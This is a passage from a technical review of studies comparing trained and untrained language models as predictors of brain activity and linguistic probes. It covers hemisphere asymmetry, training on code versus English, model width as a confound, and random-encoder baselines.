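In the largest model, with a billion weights, curvature fell as brain scores rose, with correlations stronger than −0.9 in most regions. Any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate strongly. After Liu and colleagues controlled for training time and fixed differences between layers, a relation remained in four of six regional analyses for the largest model, but in at most one for each smaller model. This is weak evidence that smoother paths cause better predictions. The study also didn't test static embeddings, so it doesn't rule out a purely lexical gain.

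### The left hemisphere

Damage to the left hemisphere is the classic cause of aphasia, but early encoding studies found that language models predicted both hemispheres about equally well. In 2024, Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier reported that this symmetry disappears with larger and better models, and that a left-hemisphere advantage emerges as a model trains.

Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier (2026), in *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations*, then asked which of a model's abilities develops along with this advantage. They took ten versions of OLMo-2, a model with 7 billion weights, from different points in its training. They used each version to predict the averaged brain responses of 49 people listening to *The Little Prince*, always testing on a held-out run of the audiobook.

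The difference between the hemispheres increased abruptly during the same stretch of training in which the model learned to prefer "Whose hat should Tonya wear?" to "Whose should Tonya wear hat?" and began to write well-formed text. The increase did not coincide with progress in arithmetic, in matching brackets, or in tests of world knowledge and reasoning. Results were similar with two Pythia models and with French and Chinese listeners.

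Comparing the hemispheres has an advantage over using a plain brain score. If word rate affects both hemispheres equally, subtracting one hemisphere's score from the other cancels its effect. A growing difference is therefore hard to explain by a stimulus property that any network can track.

However, neither the OLMo-2 nor the Pythia versions included an untrained model. The earliest OLMo-2 version had already been trained on a billion tokens, about as many as the web-trained GPT-2 needed to reach its plateau on Pereira2018, and the earliest Pythia version on about 30 million. Hosseini and colleagues found lower scores in the right hemisphere for all of their models, and their list of models includes the untrained one. Some left-hemisphere advantage may therefore exist before training, in which case only its growth would indicate learning. The growth could also be partly lexical, since Bonnasse-Gahot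 and Pallier compared it with tests of grammar, knowledge and reasoning but not with the quality of the model's word vectors.

### Training on proteins

If learned language is what matters, training the same kind of network on something else shouldn't help. Parra tested this in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* with three transformers trained to fill in missing parts of protein sequences. On the 243-sentence experiment of Pereira2018, none scored above 0.03 as a fraction of the noise ceiling, while the weakest model trained on text scored 0.23.

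The gap is large, but it doesn't measure the effect of learning language. A protein model's vocabulary is little more than the letters for amino acids, and the paper doesn't explain how these models took in English sentences. A network that receives "habitats" as a string of letters or unknown symbols is at a disadvantage whatever its weights are. The study had no untrained control that could have revealed this disadvantage. Other studies have found that untrained networks with a text tokenizer score well above 0.03 on this dataset, so the protein models probably did worse than random weights would have. The comparison also can't separate word knowledge from grammar, because protein models lack both.

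### English against code

A year later, *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (Parra, 2026) corrected most of these weaknesses. Models trained on computer code also get positive brain scores, possibly because code teaches a network abstract structure that language shares. If so, a high-level programming language such as Python should help most, followed by C, assembly language, and machine code. If English itself matters instead, a network trained on English should score clearly higher than networks trained on any of the four.

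Parra trained 25 copies of GPT-2-small, which has 12 layers. Five copies learned from TinyStories, a collection of simple English stories, and five from each kind of code. The C, assembly and machine-code collections contained the same programs in three forms. All the networks shared one tokenizer and one training procedure, and three more with the same tokenizer kept their random weights. To avoid picking a favourable layer, Parra averaged the scores over all twelve layers. The splits held out whole contexts, except for Tuckute2024, whose sentences are unrelated. These are the average raw correlations:

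| | Random weights | Code | English | English minus random | English minus code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira2018, 243 sentences | 0.064 | 0.069 | 0.122 | 0.057 | 0.053 |
| Tuckute2024 | 0.274 | 0.266 | 0.325 | 0.051 | 0.059 |
| Blank2014 | 0.040 | 0.049 | 0.054 | 0.014 | 0.005 |
| Fedorenko2016 | 0.175 | 0.170 | 0.170 | −0.004 | 0.000 |

Models trained on English scored clearly higher than models trained on code on the first two benchmarks, and the code models scored close to models with random weights. So when a code model has a positive brain score, an untrained network would probably have done about as well. The programming languages did not rank in the predicted order on any benchmark.

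The random networks also did quite well, reaching 52% of the English networks' score on Pereira2018 and 84% on Tuckute2024. The Tuckute2024 result is more informative because its sentences are isolated and all six words long, so the English networks' advantage there can't come from tracking word count or position in a passage. The Pereira2018 result is less clear because Parra did not include a position and word rate baseline. In the 243-sentence experiment, the software also gave the networks earlier sentences from other passages on the same topic, a problem Hadidi and colleagues corrected in their reanalysis.

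Every English network also scored higher than every random one on these two benchmarks, but neither difference was statistically significant after correction for the study's twelve tests (corrected p = 0.145 for both). This is probably because the study used only three random networks, too few to estimate precisely how much such networks vary. Random networks need no training, so a larger sample would have required little extra compute.

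On Blank2014 and Fedorenko2016, training on English had no detectable advantage over training on code. This fits the reanalysis by Hadidi and colleagues, in which learned content explained little in those recordings beyond what simple baselines explained.

The networks were trained less equally than the design suggests. Each processed about 490 million tokens, but that meant slightly more than one pass through the English stories, nearly seven passes through the Python files and a third of a pass through the assembly code. Parra also tested only one small architecture, so the results can't confirm or rule out some researchers' claim that the benefit of training vanishes in large models.

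Parra repeated the comparison without a fitted readout, by correlating dissimilarity matrices (RDMs) from the networks and the brain. On the 243-sentence experiment, the networks trained on English reached 0.14, about twice the value for those trained on code or given random weights. But on the 384-sentence experiment and on Fedorenko2016, the networks trained on machine code had the highest values. Those networks had collapsed most of their variation into about three directions, which makes them an unlikely model of language processing, so their high values are another reason to be careful with RDM scores.

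### What the English networks had learned

English stories contain the words that participants read in the scanner, but training on those words isn't enough to raise a network's score if they appear in the wrong kind of text. The Python files contain 98% of the different words in the Pereira2018 sentences, mostly in names and text strings, and the networks trained on them still scored about as low as random ones.

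Parra then replaced every content word in the stories with a made-up word, using the same substitute each time a word appeared. New networks trained on this text scored 0.115 on the 243-sentence experiment, compared with 0.107 for networks trained on the original stories. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

The interpretation of this result depends on whether the test sentences also contained the made-up words. If they did, the networks could have learned the usual word vectors under new names, because the substitution preserves which words occur together, and the result would be compatible with a purely lexical gain. If the test sentences were in ordinary English, the networks had never learned their content words, so the score must come from something else, such as function words and familiar sentence patterns. Parra's conclusion that the networks do well "without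 familiar content-word forms" suggests that the test sentences were in ordinary English, but Parra doesn't say so outright.

In a further experiment, Parra altered the stories in two ways. In one version, he shuffled the words within each sentence. In another, he replaced each content word with a random word of the same class, such as a noun with another noun, which destroyed most information about which words belong together. Neither change detectably lowered the score, and networks trained on text with both changes still scored 0.096.

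This result is a problem for the view that the benefit of training comes from meaning or syntax. Random networks averaged 0.064 on a slightly different summary of the same benchmark, so training on the doubly damaged text seems to have produced most of the gain. Such text still shows how common each word is, which words are function words, and roughly how many nouns and verbs a sentence contains. Learning this may be enough to improve predictions on these 243 sentences. With only three networks per condition, the comparison could have missed real differences of about 0.01.

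Parra also tested which parts of the network hold the useful learning. When Parra copied all twelve layers of an English network into a code network but kept the code network's token vectors, the scores were about 0.07 or lower, no better than before. When the English token and position vectors were copied too, the first four layers were enough to reach the English network's score of 0.114. The low scores without those vectors don't show that the layers had learned nothing useful, because the layers had adapted to token vectors that the code network didn't have.

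In the last of these experiments, Parra trained the code networks further on about 4 million tokens of English stories, updating only their token vectors. Scores rose by 0.028 on average, compared with 0.002 after the same amount of extra training on code (p = 0.023). The rise is about half the gap between English and code networks on this benchmark. New token vectors can therefore supply a good part of what English training adds, even when the other layers have learned only from code. The other half seems to require layers trained to use those vectors.

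### The listener's language

Training on the wrong human language is a subtler control than training on code. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) compared two models with the same architecture and 7 billion weights each. About 90% of LLaMA-2's training text was English, and an estimated 55% of Baichuan2's was Chinese. The brain data came from 112 people who heard *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French, and the researchers tested on held-out runs.

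| | English listeners | Chinese listeners | French listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 (mostly English) | 0.213 | 0.117 | 0.171 |
| Baichuan2 (mostly Chinese) | 0.149 | 0.198 | 0.131 |
| Noise ceiling | 0.251 | 0.234 | 0.243 |

Each model did best with listeners of its main training language. The three groups were scanned at different sites, but that can't explain why the models' ranking changes between groups, because both models predict the same recordings within each group. Position and word rate can't explain it either, since both models receive the same words at the same times.

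The tokenizers could explain some of the reversal. LLaMA-2's tokenizer splits a Chinese word into 3.8 tokens on average, and Baichuan2's into 1.6. Guo and colleagues represented each word by its last token, which for LLaMA-2 is often a fragment of a Chinese word. Untrained versions of the two models would have the same tokenizers and could show how much of the reversal comes from them, but the researchers report no such control. They report no results for static embeddings either. A model trained on little Chinese will have poor vectors for Chinese words, so a purely lexical explanation is enough.

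A direct comparison with static embeddings on the same recordings supports that explanation to some extent. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared multilingual BERT with FastText, a set of static word vectors. FastText predicted brain responses at least as well as BERT in all three languages. However, BERT received only the current utterance, about 15 words on average, so it had little context to use. Overall scores were also several times lower than those of Guo and colleagues, who used different brain regions and a different analysis, so the results may not be comparable.

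Yang and colleagues also checked whether BERT's last layer explains anything that its input vectors don't. They fitted both together and subtracted the variance that the input vectors explain alone. The difference was significantly positive in 46 of 416 brain regions for English listeners, while the input vectors explained nothing unique in any region. Context therefore added something beyond single words, but this gain need not come from training. The last layer of an untrained BERT also mixes in surrounding words, and the researchers did not test an untrained BERT.

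## Measuring what training adds when models differ in width

Most of the comparisons so far subtract an untrained network's score from the trained network's score. This difference, or training increment, is harder to interpret when researchers compare small models with large ones, because larger language models usually have wider layers. The smallest GPT-2 represents each token as a vector of 768 numbers, while OPT-66B, Meta's model with 66 billion parameters (trainable weights), uses 9,216. Each number is a feature in the regression, so comparing models of different sizes also means comparing regressions with different numbers of features.

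### Why more random features fit better

Suppose a text has 4,000 different words, all equally common, and each word has a characteristic reading time. If we give every word a random vector of $k$ numbers and fit a regression from these vectors to reading times with plenty of data, it explains on average $k/4000$ of the variance between words, up to 100%. That is 13% with 512 features, 51% with 2,048 and all of it with 4,096. The vectors only identify the words, so wider ones work better because they make a better lookup table. The benefit carries over to held-out data if the same words occur there.

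Trained vectors can do well with fewer features because they encode useful properties, such as how common a word is. The training increment can therefore be large at a width of 512. At 4,096, the random vectors already reproduce everything that depends on the word alone, so training adds nothing. The increment in this example shrinks with width even if training works equally well in every model.

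In fMRI experiments with a few hundred sentences, width helps in other ways. A random projection to 512 dimensions typically changes the squared distance between two sentences by about 6%, and one to 5,120 dimensions by 2%, so wider random features give the regression a more accurate picture of which sentences share words. Ordinary least squares also becomes unreliable when there are about as many features as training sentences. With $n$ sentences and $p$ independent, normally distributed features, where $p > n + 1$, noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in the training responses adds

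$$\sigma^2 \, \frac{n}{p - n - 1}$$

to the variance of a prediction. For 308 sentences, that is $1.5\sigma^2$ with 512 features and $0.06\sigma^2$ with 5,120. The activations of a real network are correlated, and extra width can also dilute the useful part of a prediction, so these figures are only illustrative. But they show how a narrow model can have a handicap that has nothing to do with language.

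### Scores that rise with model size

Several studies have found that larger models predict brain responses better. Antonello, Vaidya and Huth, in *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* (2023), used about 20 hours of recordings from each of three people and found that prediction improved by roughly 4.4% with every tenfold increase in parameters. Performance fell for models above 30 billion parameters, where the regression had more features than data points. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier replicated the upward trend in *fMRI predictors based on language models of increasing complexity* (2024). Aw and colleagues, in *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain* (2023), reported a correlation of 0.95 between brain scores and the logarithm of model size. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) found that models with 3 billion parameters matched larger ones,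 while those with about 1 billion fell short.

We can't tell from such a trend alone whether the larger models score higher because they have learned more or because they are wider. Using a single number per word, whatever the model's size, can take width out of the comparison. The usual choice is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to a word in its context. With surprisal, the trend reverses. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found that surprisal from larger models predicted reading times less well. Lin and Schuler (2025), in *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly*, found the same for fMRI with 17 models and two datasets. On one dataset, the decline remained significant when they held out whole stories.

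Lin and Schuler suspect the same cause that earlier work identified for reading times. Larger models predict rare words better, so their surprisal for these words is too low to match the time people spend on them. But surprisal leaves out most of what a model's vectors contain, so a decline in its fit can't show how much training adds to the vectors.

### An untrained counterpart for every size

Lin and colleagues kept the full vectors and used untrained networks to control for width. They first repeated the usual analysis with the final layers of 25 trained models, which came from five families and had between 124 million and 66 billion parameters. Scores rose significantly with size on three of five corpora.

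They then tested seven Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and vectors of 512 to 5,120 numbers. They took activations at a quarter, half, three quarters and the full depth of each network, both before training (step 0) and after all 143,000 training steps, or about 300 billion tokens. Every regression also included a simple baseline, which was the sentence's position and length for Pereira2018 and the word's position in its sentence for the other corpora.

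| Corpus | Participants | Material | Untrained scores rise with size | Training increment in the larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Stories, reading times | 181 | 10 stories | At all four depths | Smaller |
| Dundee, eye tracking | 10 | 67 newspaper articles | At all four depths | Smaller |
| Provo, eye tracking | 84 | 55 short passages | At all four depths | About zero |
| Natural Stories, fMRI | 78 | The same stories, heard | At one depth | About zero |
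| Pereira2018, fMRI | 8 and 6 | 96 and 72 passages | At all four depths | About zero |

The trained networks generally scored higher than the untrained ones, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. It shrank in all 20 tests (five corpora at four depths), and significantly in 14 of them. Lin and colleagues calculated that 14 significant results out of 20 would be very unlikely by chance (p < 0.001). This overstates the evidence, because all the tests used the same seven models, and tests at different depths also used the same brain or reading data. However, the gap also fell to about zero on the same three corpora when they compared the 25 models from the first experiment with untrained versions, using one random draw for each.

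Lin and colleagues attribute most of the advantage of large models to the extra freedom that more features give a regression, and to reservoir computing, in which a trained readout uses a fixed random network. On this account, the rising scores of untrained transformers are not evidence for the architecture. They also make the stronger claim that large language models may process sentences quite differently from people and that the mismatch grows with model size. They suggest that very large untrained networks might model human expectations better than trained ones.

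The design can't completely separate width from other properties that change with model size. Only two of the seven Pythia models, those with 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters, have the same width. In the audiobook study by Pasquiou and colleagues, GPT-2 gained more from training when it had more layers, so the gain can also grow with depth.

### Penalties and ceilings

Lin and colleagues repeated the main analysis with $R^2$ in place of $r$ and found a significant decline in 15 of 20 tests. With ridge regression, the decline was significant in 14 tests for $r$ and 13 for $R^2$, at both penalties they tried (0.1 and 1).

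These penalties are so small that the ridge regressions may hardly differ from ordinary least squares. The effective number of features that a ridge regression uses is

$$\mathrm{df}(\lambda) = \sum_i \frac{s_i^2}{s_i^2 + \lambda} ,$$

where the $s_i$ are the singular values of the feature matrix, which measure how much the sentences vary along each independent direction. Take 308 sentences with 5,120 standardised features that vary equally in all directions, so that each $s_i^2$ is about 5,120. A penalty of 1 then leaves 307.9 effective features, almost enough to fit every training response exactly. Hadidi and colleagues searched penalties up to $2^{19}$, or 524,288, which would leave about three. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the exact numbers would differ, but a fair test of regularisation would choose the penalty separately for each model.

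A noise ceiling could also shrink the increment, since a trained model close to the ceiling has little room to outscore its untrained counterpart. Lin and colleagues checked this on the two corpora for which Schrimpf and colleagues had published ceilings. On Natural Stories reading times, every score was far below the ceiling of 0.76. On Pereira2018, only the trained 12-billion-parameter model reached the ceiling, at one of four depths, and the increment had already vanished in smaller models with lower scores. The ceiling therefore doesn't explain the decline.

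### Neighbouring sentences in Pereira2018

For Pereira2018, Lin and colleagues followed the cross-validation procedure of Schrimpf and colleagues, who used shuffled splits. If 80% of the sentences are randomly assigned to the training data, a test sentence from a four-sentence passage has a 99% chance of sharing its passage with at least one training sentence. The regression can exploit this overlap whether the features are trained or untrained.

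Autocorrelation could account for much of both scores. When Feghhi and colleagues used shuffled splits, trained GPT2-XL added little to the variance explained by their autocorrelation model. The gain was 15% of that model's $R^2$ in the 384-sentence experiment and 38% in the 243-sentence one.

Shuffling can also hide part of the increment. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that holding out whole topics on Pereira2018 halved the scores of trained models and reduced those of untrained models by more than half. Suppose a trained model scores 0.30 and an untrained one 0.25 with a shuffled split, an increment of 0.05. If holding out whole topics lowers these scores to 0.15 and 0.075, the increment rises to 0.075.

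Lin and colleagues found that position and length did about as well as several of the smallest untrained Pythia models, and that larger untrained models did better. They conclude that the account by Feghhi and colleagues, who tested nothing larger than GPT2-XL, doesn't extend to wider networks. But Feghhi and colleagues held out whole passages. The larger networks could be scoring higher because they match neighbouring sentences more accurately, which could be tested by repeating the analysis with contiguous splits.

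### Repeated texts in the other corpora

The other corpora can show whether the zero increments depend on shuffled sentences. For the Natural Stories fMRI data, Lin and colleagues cut the recordings into 30-second chunks and used each whole chunk for either fitting or testing. Neighbouring images can be split between fitting and testing only where two chunks meet, although slower drifts can still extend from one chunk into the next. The increment fell to about zero here too, so the procedure used for Pereira2018 can't be the only cause.

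Width doesn't explain this result well either, because untrained scores on this corpus rose with size at only one of the four depths. Training may add little that is detectable in such noisy data. On Blank2014, which uses eight of the same stories, Parra's English-trained networks also beat random ones by only 0.014.

The reading-time corpora raise a different problem. Lin and colleagues split the data by data point but don't say whether the same passages, read by different people, occur in both the fitting and the test data. If they do, a regression can learn how long a word in a particular sentence takes some people to read, then use that to predict other people's times. A sufficiently wide network can make this possible just by giving each word in the text a different vector.

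The increment vanished on Provo but not on Dundee, which is consistent with this explanation. In Provo, 84 people read the same 55 short passages and contributed about 1,260 usable data points each, so the whole text is at most a few thousand words. A vector of 4,096 or 5,120 numbers could act as a lookup table for nearly all of it, whether or not the network was trained. The Dundee articles are much longer, with about 19,600 usable points per reader, and none of the Pythia models is wide enough to separate all those words. Two corpora are too few to confirm the explanation, but holding out whole passages in Provo would test it directly.

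Random networks don't always do so well. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025) compared language models with brain responses to natural speech and found that untrained models predicted these responses very poorly, while larger trained models matched them better than smaller ones. The evidence therefore supports using an untrained control at every width, but not the conclusion that training stops mattering at a few billion parameters.

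### The same number of units from every model

Another way to control for width is to give every regression the same number of features. AlKhamissi and colleagues selected 128 units from each of eight Pythia models, which ranged from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They chose the units with the sentences-versus-nonwords test used for SUMA, then averaged brain scores over five datasets with topics, stories or story segments held out.

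Larger models had no advantage in this comparison, and the average score was lower at 6.9 billion parameters than at 1 billion. The ranking changed little when the team selected 1,024 or 4,096 units instead. This supports the claim that width explains much of the usual rise in scores with model size.

Training clearly raised the scores. They stayed close to the untrained level for the first 128 million tokens, then climbed steeply and peaked at around 8 billion tokens. The curves looked similar for small and large models. With 128 units and contiguous splits, the gain from training therefore persists at a few billion parameters, whereas it vanished at that size on three corpora with full-width vectors.

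AlKhamissi and colleagues also predicted activity in the visual area V1 from three of the models on Pereira2018. The V1 scores hardly changed over training, while the language network scores rose. Longer sentences put more letters on the screen, which presumably affects V1 too, so better tracking of sentence length should have raised the V1 scores as well. It therefore probably can't explain the rise in the language network.

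Selecting a fixed number of units can put wide models at a disadvantage. 128 units equal a quarter of one layer's width in Pythia-70M, but only 3% in Pythia-6.9B. If a wider network spreads the same information over more units, the selection captures less of it. The ranking remains stable with 4,096 units, which makes this less of a concern but doesn't rule it out.

### What subtraction hides

Even when two networks have the same width, the difference between their scores doesn't show how much of the explained variance they share. Suppose trained features reach an $R^2$ of 0.09 and untrained features 0.04. A joint regression on both sets could reach 0.09, or it could reach 0.12:

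| | Joint $R^2$ of 0.09 | Joint $R^2$ of 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained minus untrained | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Added by trained features to untrained ones | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Added by untrained features to trained ones | 0 | 0.03 |
| Shared by both | 0.04 | 0.01 |

With a joint $R^2$ of 0.09, the trained network explains everything the untrained one does and more. With 0.12, each explains something the other misses. The subtraction gives 0.05 in both cases because it is the difference between the two unique contributions:

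$$R^2_T - R^2_U = (R^2_{T+U} - R^2_U) - (R^2_{T+U} - R^2_T) ,$$

where $T$ stands for the trained features and $U$ for the untrained ones.

The increment can therefore be zero even when training has a real effect. If the trained and untrained networks each have an $R^2$ of 0.06 and together they reach 0.10, each adds 0.04 to the other. This could happen if training makes the meanings of words easier to recover from a network but their exact identity harder. The untrained network would then predict responses that depend on particular words, and the trained one would predict responses shared by words with similar meanings. If we could measure all the variances exactly, subtracting the untrained $R^2$ from the trained $R^2$ would give a lower bound on what training adds, because the untrained features' unique contribution can't be negative.

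Subtracting correlations is also a problem because equal differences in $r$ don't correspond to equal differences in explained variance. For well-calibrated predictions, $R^2$ is about $r^2$. If training adds 0.03 to an untrained $R^2$ of 0.01, the correlation rises from 0.10 to 0.20, but if the untrained $R^2$ is 0.09, the same addition raises it only from 0.30 to 0.35. Untrained scores usually rise with width, so the increment in $r$ would shrink even if training always added the same amount of explained variance. Lin and colleagues also found a decline in $R^2$, so this can't fully explain their result, but it makes the size of the decline in $r$ hard to interpret.

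### Joint regressions

Variance partitioning measures the unique contributions directly. Hadidi and colleagues applied it to simple stimulus properties, and the same formula works with an untrained network in place of those properties.

The drawback is that a joint regression has twice as many features. For the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model on Pereira2018, it would have 10,240 features to fit on about 308 training sentences. Overfitting can then make the joint $R^2$ lower than that of the trained features alone. If the joint regression in the example reached 0.07, the untrained features would seem to contribute −0.02 and the trained ones 0.03.

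Banded ridge regression reduces the problem, as do the overfitting corrections that Feghhi and colleagues and later Hadidi and colleagues applied. But Feghhi and colleagues picked the best-scoring combination of features for each voxel, which tends to inflate the result because the test scores are noisy. Applying the correction to each participant's average score instead reduces the effect of noise in single voxels.

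Even with these corrections, a trained network might improve the predictions simply because it adds features. A useful control is to add a second untrained network to the first, with the same width but different random weights. Only the improvement beyond that control would reflect what the trained weights contribute.

According to the review *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), an earlier version of the study by Lin and colleagues also tested how well trained vectors predict the variance that untrained ones leave unexplained. Larger models again had no advantage, and the unique contribution of training sometimes shrank with size. This method is closer to variance partitioning than subtraction is. But it can underestimate what the trained features would add in a joint regression if the analyst fits the untrained features first and then keeps their weights fixed.

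### Equal widths and measures without a regression

Principal component analysis (PCA) can reduce every layer to the same number of features by keeping the directions in which its activations vary most, but these may not be the directions that best predict the brain. A trained network may also concentrate its variance in a few directions while a random one spreads it out, so 50 components can preserve very different shares of each network's variance. Random projection to a common width avoids favouring high-variance directions, but it adds random error, so the analyst should average results over several projections.

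The dimensionality reduction also has to apply to the model's features. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* found that its main results survived PCA with 50 components and concluded that high dimensionality didn't explain them. But that analysis applied PCA to the fMRI data and left the language models' features at full width, so it doesn't address the advantage that a wider model has in a regression.

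RDMs and centered kernel alignment (CKA) don't use regression, so a wide layer gains no advantage from having more fitted weights. But their scores also depend on model activity that is unrelated to the brain response. When AlKhamissi and colleagues averaged CKA over eight Pythia models and several brain datasets, untrained models scored higher than trained ones, and trained models scored about as high for random tokens as for the real text. Regression separated real text from random tokens most clearly, which is a reason to keep using it, with a control for width.

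## Random encoders in linguistic probing

Probing researchers found strong untrained baselines three years before the brain-encoding debate began. Their experiments show more clearly what random weights preserve, because linguistic labels are much less noisy than brain recordings, a probe can train on 100,000 sentences instead of a few hundred, and researchers can test one property at a time.

### Ten properties of a sentence

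*What you can cram into a single vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) introduced ten probing tasks for sentence encoders, which turn a sentence into one vector. In some tasks, the probe predicts a surface property of the sentence, such as its length or which of 1,000 mid-frequency words it contains. In others, the probe predicts the tense of the main verb or the sequence of main phrases, such as a noun phrase, a verb phrase and a full stop. In the hardest tasks, the probe has to detect whether the sentence was altered. One altered sentence reads "I wanted to know if it was real or a spoonful", where "spoonful" replaced "ploy".

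One of the encoders Conneau and colleagues tested was a bidirectional LSTM, both with random weights and after several kinds of training. They pooled its output by taking each unit's highest value across the sentence. In *No Training Required*, Wieting and Kiela (2019) ran the same tasks on wider random encoders and compared them with two trained encoders. One of the trained encoders was SkipThought, which had learned to predict the sentences before and after a given sentence in a book. The table shows accuracy in percent. The first three columns of scores come from Conneau and colleagues and the last two from Wieting and Kiela.

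| Property | Average of word vectors | Untrained LSTM | LSTM trained to translate | Random LSTM | SkipThought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length, in six bins | 66.6 | 73.3 | 80.1 | 72.8 | 79.9 |
| Which of 1,000 words it contains | 91.6 | 88.8 | 58.3 | 94.1 | 79.9 |
| Tense of the main verb | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 | 86.6 | 90.2 |
| Subject singular or plural | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.3 | 84.0 | 86.2 |
| Object singular or plural | 79.8 | 81.9 | 89.1 | 79.5 | 83.4 |
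| Depth of the parse tree | 37.1 | 46.2 | 51.7 | 35.6 | 39.5 |
| Sequence of main phrases | 68.1 | 71.8 | 81.9 | 76.2 | 82.1 |
| Two adjacent words swapped or not | 50.8 | 70.6 | 73.7 | 55.2 | 69.4 |
| Two clauses swapped or not | 54.8 | 68.3 | 75.4 | 63.1 | 68.9 |
| One word replaced or not | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.2 | 49.7 | 54.5 |

The random encoders do about as well as the trained ones on tasks that depend on particular words. They are better on word content and close behind on tense. They fall further behind on most tasks that depend on word order or phrase structure.

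All of these encoders used pretrained word vectors (fastText in the first study, GloVe in the second), so none was wholly untrained. The tense task illustrates how much these vectors help. The main verbs in the test sentences never served as main verbs in the probe's training sentences, so the probe could not memorise them. But pretrained vectors already contain information about tense, and in 95.2% of the test sentences the main verb's tense is also the most common tense in the sentence. Averaging the vectors is therefore enough to reach 89.1% accuracy.

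Conneau and colleagues concluded from the untrained LSTM's results that its architecture must contain "priors that are intrinsically good for sentence representations". This resembles the later claim that transformers are brain-like before training. A random recurrent network mixes its inputs in an order-dependent way, so it should detect swapped words better than averaged vectors can. The untrained LSTM's 73.3% score on detecting replaced words is harder to believe. Averaged vectors do little better than chance on this task, and word order alone shouldn't help, because the replacement can occur anywhere in the sentence. Six of the seven trained versions scored almost exactly the same as the untrained one.

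Wieting and Kiela's random LSTM scored at chance on this replaced-word task, and neither paper explains the discrepancy. The two studies used different word vectors and network widths, but a software artefact could also be responsible. Encoders process sentences in batches and pad the shorter ones with zeros. Wieting and Kiela found that some earlier code included this padding when it took the maximum, which turned negative values into zeros for some sentences. In one sentiment dataset, 91% of the affected sentences were positive, so a classifier could use the zeros to predict the label. They didn't check whether this also happened in the probing tasks. Until someone does, the high untrained score for replaced words is poor evidence about meaning.

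Wieting and Kiela also tested their encoders on ten practical tasks, such as classifying sentiment or judging whether one sentence follows from another. The best random encoder averaged 1.7 points below InferSent, an encoder trained on a large set of labelled sentence pairs. It averaged 0.4 points above SkipThought, which took about a month to train but used older word vectors.

Width contributed to these results, as it does in brain encoding. Randomly projecting the 300-dimensional GloVe vectors to 4,096 dimensions raised question-classification accuracy from 81.5% to 88.8%. A linear projection alone adds nothing a linear classifier can use, so the gain presumably comes from nonlinear steps that could follow it, such as taking the maximum. Wieting and Kiela therefore recommend comparing a trained encoder with a random projection of the same width.

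### Random word vectors

In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) randomised every parameter, including the word vectors. They probed LSTMs for 45 part-of-speech tags and 1,327 supertags, which are more detailed and also specify what a word combines with. For example, the supertag of "running" in "she was running the office" indicates that it takes a noun phrase as its object.

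The probes were trained on all of the available data, a tenth of it, or a hundredth of it. A simple baseline gave each word its most frequent tag in the training data. The table shows accuracy for the better layer of each LSTM. The trained LSTM is a bidirectional language model that was trained on 63 million sentences.

| Property and share of probe data | Most frequent tag of the word | Untrained LSTM | Trained LSTM |
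|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 100% | 89.9 | 93.7 | 96.9 |
| Part of speech, 10% | 88.6 | 90.5 | 96.1 |
| Part of speech, 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |
| Supertag, 100% | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 |
| Supertag, 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
| Supertag, 1% | 62.3 | 60.9 | 83.9 |

When the probe is trained on all the data, the untrained network improves on the simple baseline by over half as much as the trained network does for part of speech, and by nearly two thirds as much for supertags. With 1% of the data, it falls below the baseline. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe was memorising combinations of neighbouring words and their tags, which takes many examples. To test this, they trained classifiers to use a single hidden state to identify a word a few positions away. Untrained LSTMs did better than every trained one. Training had made neighbouring words harder to identify, even though it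 made their grammatical roles easier to predict.

One per cent of the data is about 400 sentences, roughly as many as in the larger Pereira2018 experiment. Memorising word combinations helps a probe little with so few sentences. This fits the finding that untrained brain scores on that dataset come almost entirely from position and length, which a regression can learn from a small sample.

Wieting and Kiela also repeated their practical tasks with random word vectors, which lowered the best scores by 5.4 points on average. The smallest drop, 0.9 points, was in recognising paraphrases, where a word can still help if it occurs in both sentences because its random vector is the same in each. Drawing the random LSTM's weights and word vectors from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 reduced its correlation with human similarity ratings to 0.295, compared with 0.624 under a standard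 initialisation rule.

### Morphology in 42 languages

The largest of these comparisons, *Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models* (Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues, 2023), tests transformers on 247 tasks in 42 languages. In each task, a probe identifies one grammatical feature of a target word in a sentence, such as the tense of "read" in "I read your letter yesterday". Each probe had only 2,000 training examples.

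| Average accuracy (%) | Multilingual BERT | XLM-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 90.4 | 91.8 |
| Trained word vectors, random layers | 73.5 | 74.7 |
| Fully random | 67.0 | 70.1 |
| Always the most common label | 41.0 | 41.0 |

The fully random networks score far above the majority baseline and far below the trained networks. Part of their success may come from the tokenizer. Grammatical endings often become separate tokens, and multilingual BERT's tokenizer splits the target words into 3.1 pieces on average. A probe that has learned what a common ending means can use that ending to classify words it has not seen.

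Masking neighbouring words or shuffling the sentence changed the random networks' accuracy by less than one percentage point but clearly hurt the trained networks' accuracy. The trained networks also drew more on the words before the target than on those after it, while the random networks did not. Acs and colleagues conclude that random networks rely mostly on word identity, so they decided against using them as baselines. But that seems a good reason to include them, because a high score on a network that offers little besides word identity shows how much of a task word identity can solve.

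### An encoder cannot add information

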